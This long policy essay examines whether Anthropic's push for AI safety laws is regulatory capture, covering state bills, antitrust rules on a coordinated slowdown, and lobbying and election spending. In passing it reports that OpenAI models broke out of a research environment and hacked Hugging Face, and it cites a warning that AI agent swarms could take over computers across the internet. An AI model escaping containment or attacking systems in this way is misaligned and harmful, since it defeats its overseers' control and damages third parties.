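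Anthropic's most important competitors are large. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as developers with safety practices similar to its own. A rule that all four already meet gives Anthropic no advantage over the other three. It could still help all four against companies further behind, but then each of them had a reason to ask for it. Amodei wrote in August that six months earlier most of the industry had been pushing to override state regulation, with no federal system in view to replace it. If he is right, the companies that stood to gain as much as Anthropic from such a rule were working against it. They may have cared more about their own freedom to act, which would suggest that they expected the rules to hurt them more than the protection from competitors would help.

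The second premise is that Anthropic seeks rules it already meets. This is largely true of SB 53, but a company that sincerely believed in a precaution would also adopt it before asking for a law.

Developers of open-weight models have a better claim to be at risk, though whether a law harms them depends on which duties it contains. Anyone can download and run such a model, so after release the developer cannot watch how people use it, withdraw it or stop them from removing its safeguards. A duty to publish a safety framework costs an open developer no more than a closed one. A duty to monitor users or shut a model down might be cheap for Anthropic but impossible for a company that gives its models away.

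In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the conservative columnist Erick Erickson named Meta as the company most exposed to a federal approval process. He wrote that its open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months and would catch up unless Washington prevented it. Meta can afford any audit, so the danger he describes comes from the kind of rule rather than the cost of complying. The competition among open models has also changed since he wrote. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best downloadable model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the leading closed models. The best American one came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and was about six months behind.

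Amodei supports testing open models when they come close to the frontier. Critics can object that this is when these models start to take customers from Anthropic. At that point they also become as dangerous as Anthropic's own models, without the controls that a closed developer can apply. Because greater capability makes a model both a stronger competitor and a larger risk, we can't tell from a rule's threshold which of the two its supporters had in mind. The content of the test is better evidence of their motives. A test of what a model could do after someone removes its safeguards measures a real difference between open and closed models, whereas a flat ban on releasing weights would restrict harmless models too.

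### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the most studied recent case of a technology law that may have favoured large firms. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside suppliers they used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and a standard measure of concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained relative share.

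Most of this effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's store. About a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by half.

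These results support the general claim that compliance costs can drive out some small competitors, but they are weaker evidence about SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The GDPR applied to almost every business that handled Europeans' data, with only minor relief for small firms, while the state AI laws place their main duties on a few companies. The cost of one lawyer may exceed a small app's revenue, but it is far less than a frontier developer already spends to train a model.

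The privacy law also shows that a rule can benefit companies that didn't ask for it. American technology companies lobbied hard to weaken the law while the EU was writing it, but two of the largest, Google and Facebook, then gained market share. Anyone who inferred their motives from that outcome would have wrongly concluded that they had asked for the law.

Kahn compares AI with more familiar businesses. Large restaurant chains find hygiene rules easier to meet than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and diners are better off with the rules. The car industry is concentrated, but he does not think regulation is the main reason. His examples show that fixed costs need not destroy competition, but not how much competition would survive in a market where only a few companies can afford to compete in the first place and losing one would matter more than losing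 a restaurant.

### Warnings as advertising

A product that could threaten civilisation must be very capable, so a warning about it may also work as a boast. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* quotes a June 2026 essay in which Amodei wrote that the strongest AI systems might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", and argues that someone with so much money at stake in AI should not lead the discussion of how to regulate it.

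Baker complained in August that the same warnings were hurting the industry. He thought Amodei had helped turn the public against AI, which fed opposition to new data centres and made business harder. Amodei replied that the public distrusted AI companies because they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. The two complaints do not contradict each other, since the warnings could both impress corporate customers and frighten voters. But together they leave the net commercial effect uncertain, and the third premise depends on that effect being positive.

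Some warnings help a company sell its models more than others. Announcing that a model can find thousands of software flaws may help sell it, but announcing that the company's own models misbehaved during testing is poor advertising. In September, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had had incidents similar to a serious one at OpenAI, though less severe. Listeners can also check whether a warning is true, whatever the speaker gains from it. An incident in July 2026 is evidence of danger that does not depend on Anthropic's word. OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks.

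### Motive and effect

Most of the evidence above concerns the effects of safety rules, while the claim that Anthropic advocates them for its own advantage is about motive. Legislators can judge a clause by its effects, whoever asked for it. Motive matters more when they decide how much to rely on the company's advice about effects that outsiders cannot check.

Evidence about motive would have to come from cases in which safety and commercial interest conflict. Erickson suggests one, observing that Amodei asks for transparency and outside audits in his September essay but does not mention product liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its products do. Erickson argues that audits are a fixed cost while liability grows with a product's use, so liability would cost Anthropic more than a start-up. The omission is slight evidence, because it comes from a single essay, and that essay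 was about the speed of development. But this is the right sort of test, and a company would fail it by consistently supporting only the safeguards that were cheap for it.

Erickson also points out that two early investors in Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, fund much of the movement for AI regulation. They may be planning to profit from regulation, or they may be rich people who worry about AI and fund several ways to make it safer.

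### The proposal to slow down together

Sacks had accused Anthropic of wanting the government to burden its competitors. In September 2026, he instead accused the leading companies of planning to stop competing with one another.

Anthropic had raised the idea in June, in an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. The company wrote that it would be good for the world "to have the option to slow ..." development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI, by contrast, argued that week that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

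On September 12 Amodei published his own plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. And the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents, if more capable, might be able to take over computers across the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

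- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

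He wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm that the company has done so, without halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment on evaluators, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Elon Musk also backed the call, according to Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026). In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), Berkowitz reported that the four biggest developers, which rarely agree, all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

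Sacks replied the following Friday, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." A lawsuit followed within days. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development and may have harmed paying subscribers. To win, the plaintiffs will need evidence of an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint cannot rest on parallel conduct alone, and several executives publicly praising the same essay may be only parallel conduct.

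### Why a slowdown can look like a cartel

Members of a cartel agree to produce less than they would if they competed, so buyers pay more. AI developers compete largely by releasing better models, so an agreement to release them later is a way of producing less. Each company could sell its current model for longer without losing customers to a newer one, and could put off some of the high cost of training a replacement.

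Critics can find some support in Amodei's own statements. In August he wrote that pacing the best models "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs" and helps those catching up, including developers of open models. In the September essay he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both statements can be true if the leaders lose nothing relative to one another but lose ground to the companies behind them. Whether that happens depends on how the slowdown is designed. If the limit applies only at the frontier, a challenger can catch up with Anthropic but cannot overtake it, which suits a leader that fears a sudden leap by someone else. Amodei said Anthropic prefers this design, but the employees' statement does not mention it.

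The timing also suits Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that the company was ahead in the AI race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race down.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds per se, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, without considering the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause could fall into this group because it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

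The legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies arrange it. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the other companies pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. The risk is greater if each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, because one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. A formal pact among the companies carries the most legal risk. The features that would make a pact work, such as binding commitments, notices, checks and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an agreement.

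A good motive may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their own profession. Felstead thinks a court might treat a monitored pause meant to prevent a catastrophe more favorably, since most of the people at risk are not customers. But a company's lawyers must still consider years of litigation, damages of three times the actual loss, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

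Many other kinds of cooperation are easier under antitrust law. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead lists joint testing, incident reports and shared research methods, and describes a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's public models. A federal law on research joint ventures guarantees that courts will judge such projects under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating its view of a specific plan. The department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller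 argues that existing law leaves developers more room than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Companies can legally lobby together even when they aim to hurt competitors. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of railroads that had campaigned jointly for laws against long-distance trucking, because the Sherman Act does not apply to attempts to persuade the government to pass a law. Frontier developers can therefore ask Congress as a group to impose a slowdown, though it might be illegal for them to agree on the same slowdown in private.

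### The exemption

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to protect some of these agreements. They presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) lists Google, the Heritage Foundation and several AI safety groups among the bill's supporters.

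Besides letting companies share information about spies, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026) would let them agree on "delaying or otherwise limiting" the development, training or release of AI. The agreement's only purpose must be to reduce one of the listed risks, which include help with weapons, loss of human control and AI that improves itself. Before they begin, the companies must send the Justice Department a written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. They need not wait for approval, and the department may not release the notice to the public. If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and solely to reduce the risk.

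The bill explicitly excludes price-fixing, dividing up a market and boycotts from its protection for sharing information. It does not repeat this exclusion for agreements to delay, although the sponsors' announcement describes the ban as if it covered everything. Even so, a company that used a delay as cover for fixing prices would fail the test of exclusive purpose. But a sincere agreement that also raised prices would pass. Under the bill, a judge would have to decide why the companies acted, which is the hardest question for outsiders to answer, and would give less weight to the agreement's effect on customers. The Attorney General could still obtain an order against an agreement that was likely to increase the overall danger from AI.

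*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), a House version offered in June, requires notice to the FTC as well, and removes the protection if either agency decides that the companies are acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. That version would protect customers better, but companies would depend more on the goodwill of whoever ran the agencies. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

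By October the companies had gone further and approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reported the administration's response in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had already questioned the sincerity of companies that sought safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Critics of corporate power, who rarely agree with the administration, agreed with it here. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

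Antitrust specialists were more measured than the politicians but took a similar view of a special law. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published anonymous answers from experts across the political spectrum. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that agency guidance would be enough. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought it would be better to regulate frontier models before release, since the developers had shown that they would not protect the public unprompted.

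### Racing as a market failure

Supporters of a slowdown reply that competition is causing the harm. Amanda Askell and colleagues, whom Felstead quotes, described the race as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated but each believes it gains by defecting. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. A small example with invented numbers shows the reply's strength and its limit.

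| What two developers do | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Effect on the public if racing mainly brings better products | Effect on the public if racing mainly brings danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 2 | 2 | +5 | −5 |
| A races, B slows | 4 | 1 | +3 | −3 |
| Both slow | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If B slows, A earns 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A earns 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons in the same way, so each earns 2. An enforceable agreement to slow would let each earn 3.

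Companies gain as much from an agreement to limit competition if it is a cartel as if it is a safety measure, but the effect on the public differs. In an ordinary market, buyers benefit from competition, so the law is right to forbid such agreements. But if the race to develop AI endangers people who have no say in it, the price of AI leaves out the risk to them, which economists call an externality, and companies move too fast. Legislators can't tell which case applies from the developers' enthusiasm for an agreement. They need evidence about the danger, such as the attack on Hugging Face and the results of outside tests.

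Even if the danger is real, two American companies are only part of the market. The exemption could not bind Chinese developers, and if the best of them are only about three months behind, a long pause might let them take the lead. Amodei's third step is meant to deal with this, but he concedes that some of the steps may be much harder to achieve than others.

The market-failure argument also supports a legal limit at least as well as a private agreement. Felstead points out that a statute requiring developers to stop at certain levels of capability would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Congress could then weigh safety against competition, which the Supreme Court refused to do for the engineers. An antitrust exemption would be quicker to use, but it would let the companies decide when to slow down, by how much and which competitors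 to include.

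## What the companies' lobbying record shows

An antitrust exemption would depend on the companies' good faith, and the best public evidence about that is their lobbying record. A company that wants safety rules for the public's sake will often support the same bill as one that wants them for commercial advantage. Support for a bill is evidence of motive only when one kind of company would be more likely to support it than the other.

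Bayes' rule makes this exact. After seeing what a company did, an observer's odds that it is public-spirited should be

odds before × (chance of this conduct if public-spirited ÷ chance if self-interested)

In the table, the observer starts at 50% and the chances are invented.

| What the company does | Chance if public-spirited | Chance if self-interested | Observer's new belief that it is public-spirited |
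|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a rule that costs it nothing | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Supports a rule that hurts it | 60% | 15% | 80% |
| Opposes a rule that hurts it | 40% | 85% | 32% |

Companies have mixed motives, and taking a position can involve less sacrifice than it appears to. A company risks little by supporting a strict bill that has no chance of passing. A rule can also hurt a company that supports it but hurt competitors more, which is how the strategy of raising rivals' costs works. For each of Anthropic's positions, it therefore matters how much the company expected to lose and how much its competitors would have lost.

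### Anthropic and SB 1047

California's SB 1047, with its ban on releasing the riskiest models, would have burdened Anthropic far more than SB 53 later did. In July 2024 the company asked for large changes before it would support the bill. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), recounts a social media post from early December 2026 in which Amodei described his role. He wrote that all the large AI companies hated the bill, and that he expected a veto unless at least one of them became neutral or supportive. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill himself and discussed them with its sponsor. He then developed one with Anthropic's lawyers, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and called the governor.

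The legislature accepted many of the changes. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) lists his remaining objections, including that the attorney general could still seek court orders before any harm had occurred and that the deadlines for reporting incidents were too short. But he thought the burdens were "likely to be manageable" if the state used its powers judiciously. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

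Critics focus on Anthropic's July position. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) contrasts the company's public opposition to SB 1047 with its endorsement of the "far weaker" SB 53. This contrast leaves out the company's August letter, which was friendlier to SB 1047 than anything the other large developers sent. A company that only wanted less regulation could have kept quiet once it had its amendments, so the letter is some evidence of public spirit. The letter was lukewarm, though, and a request to sign the bill would have been stronger evidence.

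SB 1047 is the best-documented case in which Anthropic changed the text of a state bill, and the change made the bill weaker. A public-spirited company might give up some of a bill's strength to improve its chances of passing, but a self-interested one would ask for the same cuts, so the amendments don't reveal Anthropic's motive. Amodei may have been right that the bill needed a neutral company, but it failed even with one.

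### The moratorium and SB 53

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the New York Times that June that ten years was too long for a technology changing so fast, and he proposed a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. Governors, attorneys general and state legislators had also opposed it, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* notes, so Anthropic can claim only a small part of the credit.

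The moratorium would have freed Anthropic and other AI companies from state rules, with no federal rules to replace them. OpenAI had asked the White House in March for relief from state AI laws. By opposing the moratorium, Anthropic gave up a benefit its largest competitor was seeking and annoyed an administration that favoured the idea.

Sacks would answer that state laws do most damage to start-ups, so a large company loses little by defending them. He has a point about a patchwork of fifty laws, since even an exempt company must pay a lawyer to confirm that it is exempt. But Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that Anthropic preferred a single federal policy and supported California's law because Congress had been too slow. A company in that position gains something from keeping state laws possible, because the threat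 of them gives Congress a reason to act. That gain exists only for a company that wants a federal law, and most of the industry did not want one.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 in September 2025 is much weaker evidence, because the bill required almost no change from the company. Amodei acknowledged to KQED that Anthropic already made the bill's disclosures about safety testing. Anthropic also praised the bill for requiring disclosure and avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. A company that wanted to keep control of its own safety decisions would prefer the same approach. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators had weakened SB 53 and dropped liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them.

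Two details count slightly in Anthropic's favour. It asked for more than the bill contained, including fuller accounts of each company's tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. The endorsement also drew a political attack five weeks later, when Sacks's accusation focused on it, according to The Decoder. But the attack is evidence of Anthropic's motives only if the company expected it, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it did.

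### Illinois and Massachusetts

Amodei wrote in December that Anthropic had promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts after SB 53 became law. He also said the company played a key part in passing Illinois's SB 315, which he called the strongest such law in the country.

The companies' positions in Illinois were more mixed than that account suggests. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills on who should be liable when AI causes a catastrophe (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Erickson complains that Amodei's September essay did not mention liability, but Anthropic had at least taken a side on it in Illinois. Both companies endorsed SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits, before it passed in May (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). The rest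 of the technology lobby fought the bill hard, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). Governor Pritzker signed it on July 6. Because OpenAI, which critics seldom call public-spirited, also endorsed the bill, Anthropic's endorsement is weak evidence that its motives differed from OpenAI's.

The companies split over a section on frontier AI that the Massachusetts senate added to an economic development bill in July 2026. It would require outside organisations to assess each leading developer's models for catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days and publish their findings, although the state could not use the findings to stop development. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, explains that these evaluators would judge the dangers of the model itself, whereas an auditor in Illinois mainly checks whether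 a company has followed its own safety guidelines. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly check of a car's brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI objected that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the dangers legislators feared. It asked the state to copy Illinois instead. Google also opposed the AI section, while the safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project supported it.

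This is the best evidence in Anthropic's favour. The reviews would cover its models as often as any other company's, take staff time and perhaps delay releases, and an outsider could publish something embarrassing about it three times a year. It also isn't clear that the reviews would burden OpenAI or Google more, since both can afford evaluators and the delay Fowler complained about would affect Anthropic as well.

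A sceptic can still find a commercial reason. Anthropic sells itself as the careful company, so published comparisons might win it customers if its models did well. In September it also promised outside evaluators continuing access, so a legal duty to admit them would require less change from it. But it had praised the Massachusetts text before making that promise, and a company can't be sure it will outperform its rivals in assessments it doesn't control.

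The larger reservation is that the proposal may never become law. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) describes its position in early December. The state house had passed its own version of the bill, without an AI section, by 148 votes to 2, and negotiators had been trying to reconcile the two chambers' versions since July 30. If they do not finish by January 5, the bill dies. A company risks less by supporting a bill in that position than by supporting one about to be signed. But OpenAI's policy executives wrote to legislators opposing the proposal in August, which suggests they thought it had a chance of passing.

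In the registration document it filed in October before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that it had advocated rules that could "slow our growth relative to competitors" (quoted in Lansing). A company can be sued for misleading investors in such a filing, so the warning is more credible than a blog post. But lawyers list every risk they can think of in these documents, and they would have included this one whatever the company's motive for supporting the rules.

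### OpenAI, Google and Meta

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman went further than Anthropic, telling a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. He risked little, because no licensing bill was close to passing. The next year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, although that bill required no licence. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

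Altman may have changed his mind for good reasons. Even so, his example is a reason not to infer too much from a chief executive's general call for regulation, and the same caution applies to Amodei's essays. A company has to make sacrifices for its principles only when legislators propose a specific bill.

OpenAI's record since then is mixed. It endorsed the Illinois audits, then cited the Illinois law as the standard Massachusetts should follow. This fits a company that can accept the strictest existing law and wants to prevent a stricter one, but it also fits a company that sincerely dislikes dealing with different rules in every state. Google has been more consistent, opposing both SB 1047 and the Massachusetts proposal. Meta opposed SB 1047 and has put most of its effort into state elections.

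### Where the money has gone

In their federal lobbying disclosures for 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million, OpenAI about $1.8 million and Anthropic about $0.7 million. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on and do not show whether a company wanted more regulation or less.

Election spending is easier to classify because the groups state their aims. Most of it goes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest in AI is Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker of campaign filings, attributes $50 million of the group's money to the venture investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and $25 million to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future asks candidates to support a "national regulatory framework for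 AI", which the news outlet NOTUS calls a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

Anthropic paid for much of the opposition to Leading the Future. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit connected to a rival network of super PACs. Leading the Future was then planning to spend $125 million during the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, and that Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the rival super PACs. The restriction probably matters less than it seems to, because Public First Action has received another $30 million from undisclosed donors and can spend more of that on campaigns if Anthropic pays for its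 other work.

The table combines the tracker's figures with those that Citation Needed, a project that follows money in politics, had compiled by July 2026.

| Network | Position on AI regulation | Money raised or set aside | Spent on elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lighter, with one federal standard overriding state laws | $75.8 million | $24.7 million |
| Meta's committees | Lighter | $65 million in the two largest | $1.9 million, in state races |
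| Public First | Stricter | $50 million given to its nonprofit, $20 million of it by Anthropic | $20.8 million |

Industry money on the side of lighter regulation comes to about $141 million, nearly seven times the $21 million that Anthropic and Amodei together gave to the other side. The watchdog group Public Citizen reports in *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* that large technology and AI corporations had given $60 million to influence the midterm elections, $50.1 million of it to Leading the Future, which favors lighter regulation.

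The sums actually spent were much closer. Meta's two largest committees were dormant, and Leading the Future kept tens of millions in reserve. In late June, Fortune (2026) reported that groups favouring stricter safety rules, the side Anthropic was on, had spent nearly $28 million on the year's elections, while groups that wanted more freedom for developers had spent $22 million.

A large part of the money went to one Democratic primary for Congress, in which the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act. Bores lost in June. Both sides then became more cautious, and Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to close general-election races by late October. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million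 on the general election by October 26 and still held $34 million.

The money achieved little in November. Leading the Future lost its biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), and Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, put the combined spending of cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million. About $170 million of that came from cryptocurrency, leaving roughly $80 million for AI. In the races where the money could have changed the outcome, most of it went to supporting candidates who lost.

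### What the money implies for the capture charge

Most of the identifiable money from large AI companies and their investors has gone toward opposing more safety regulation. If such regulation reliably shut out small companies, the large ones and their investors should be paying to promote it. Their spending fits corrosive capture better, which is what most of the policy experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared. In the cases where industry pressure demonstrably changed a law, it also made the law weaker. Legislators cut SB 53 back after lobbying, and New York dropped the audit requirement from the RAISE Act after months of negotiation. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that industry had heavy influence in those negotiations.

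OpenAI's and Google's opposition in Massachusetts is what Anthropic's critics would expect, because the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts that one company will ask for a rule and its competitors will fight it. But neither OpenAI nor Google has identified a clause in the Massachusetts text that would burden it more than Anthropic. Critics have a better case when a bill contains duties that open-weight developers cannot meet.

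Anthropic's spending also does little to support Sacks's claim that the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation. It would have had to beat opponents with several times its money, and it had no comparable political fund before February 2026. It may have persuaded legislators by other means, such as expertise and access, and Amodei's December post describes a good deal of both.

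### Amodei's reply to Bullock

Amodei was answering Charlie Bullock, the senior policy director at LawAI. Bullock had written that Anthropic's leaders were always good at saying sensible things about frontier safety legislation, but that by now people had to judge the company by its actions. Unlike Sacks, Bullock accused the company of doing too little to support the rules it said it wanted.

Amodei replied in more than 2,200 words that the company's conduct had been highly consistent with its statements. He cited the work on SB 1047, the money spent against Leading the Future, and the state campaigns, and wrote that for every opinion article he published, he did many similar things behind the scenes that took just as much of his time. He conceded mistakes over the draft federal bill that leaked in October but denied that it was a serious attempt to pass a law. He also restated that Anthropic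 wants, among other things, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and a waiting period to slow AI systems' self-improvement.

The record partly supports him. Anthropic did oppose the moratorium and support the Massachusetts reviews, and both positions had disadvantages for the company. But he has a stake in the matter and chose what to list, and much of the list concerns private conversations that outsiders cannot check. He also describes the changes to SB 1047 as an attempt to save the bill, when they were equally a reduction in what the company would have had to do.

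He wrote that a law letting officials block any model at will can turn out lax, because they never have to prove their case to a court, while officials who must go through the courts often apply stricter standards. If he is right, the usual ranking of bills by strength is unreliable, since a bill that looks weak may be strict and vice versa. That is possible, but it makes his company's record harder to test. If the company can always defend an apparently weak proposal as strict in practice, critics need to see how the clauses would work in a particular case before they can say what harm a position did.

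Amodei also wrote that critics apply the idea of regulatory capture to AI in "basically nonsensical ways". He had put it more mildly in August, when he called the Silicon Valley habit of equating regulation with capture "an overly simplified picture of the world". He is right about people who use "capture" for any rule a company supports. Neither Sacks nor the people who attacked the December post have shown the harm to the public that Carpenter and Moss's definition requires.

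The post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is unusually good evidence of the industry's part in shaping policy. He wrote that he had personally drafted alternative versions of a bill that would govern his company, and that the company had helped pass laws in other states and paid for a political campaign. Critics who want to prove capture can treat Anthropic's attempt to shape the law as established, but they still have to show that it left the public worse off.

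Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, replied to Amodei with a list of six steps to capture, which 凤凰网 reproduces. In his list, chief executives draft laws to regulate themselves, then set up committees to fund politicians, who pass the laws. Regulators receive broad discretion, the industry shapes how they use it, and consumers suffer. Massie put AI at about the third step. The early steps describe things Anthropic has done, but they would also describe a company that helped to write a good law. Only the last two steps describe capture itself, and by his own account they have not happened. SB 53 also does not fit his order, because California passed it months before Anthropic made its $20 million gift.

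## Why good intentions do not make a good regulator

The lobbying record does not show whether Anthropic is sincere, but Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks the argument can proceed without an answer. He believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, yet still calls it a mistake to let the AI industry shape its own regulation. In September Amodei argued that the industry must pace the development of frontier AI, and Karpf asks who should set that pace.

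Besides good intentions, a regulator needs certain powers and a certain relationship to the people it regulates and the people it protects. A company can't acquire these just by wanting the right things.

### Five things a regulator needs

Lawyers still cite the old principle that no one should judge their own case. In 1610 the English judge Edward Coke ruled for Thomas Bonham, whom London's College of Physicians had fined and jailed for practising medicine without its licence. The college kept half of such fines, and Coke held that it could not be both judge and party. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court threw out a conviction because the mayor who tried the case earned $12 by convicting and nothing by acquitting. The Court applied the rule even though "men of the highest honor and the greatest self-sacrifice" might judge fairly on those terms, so no one has to investigate a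 judge's character to apply it.

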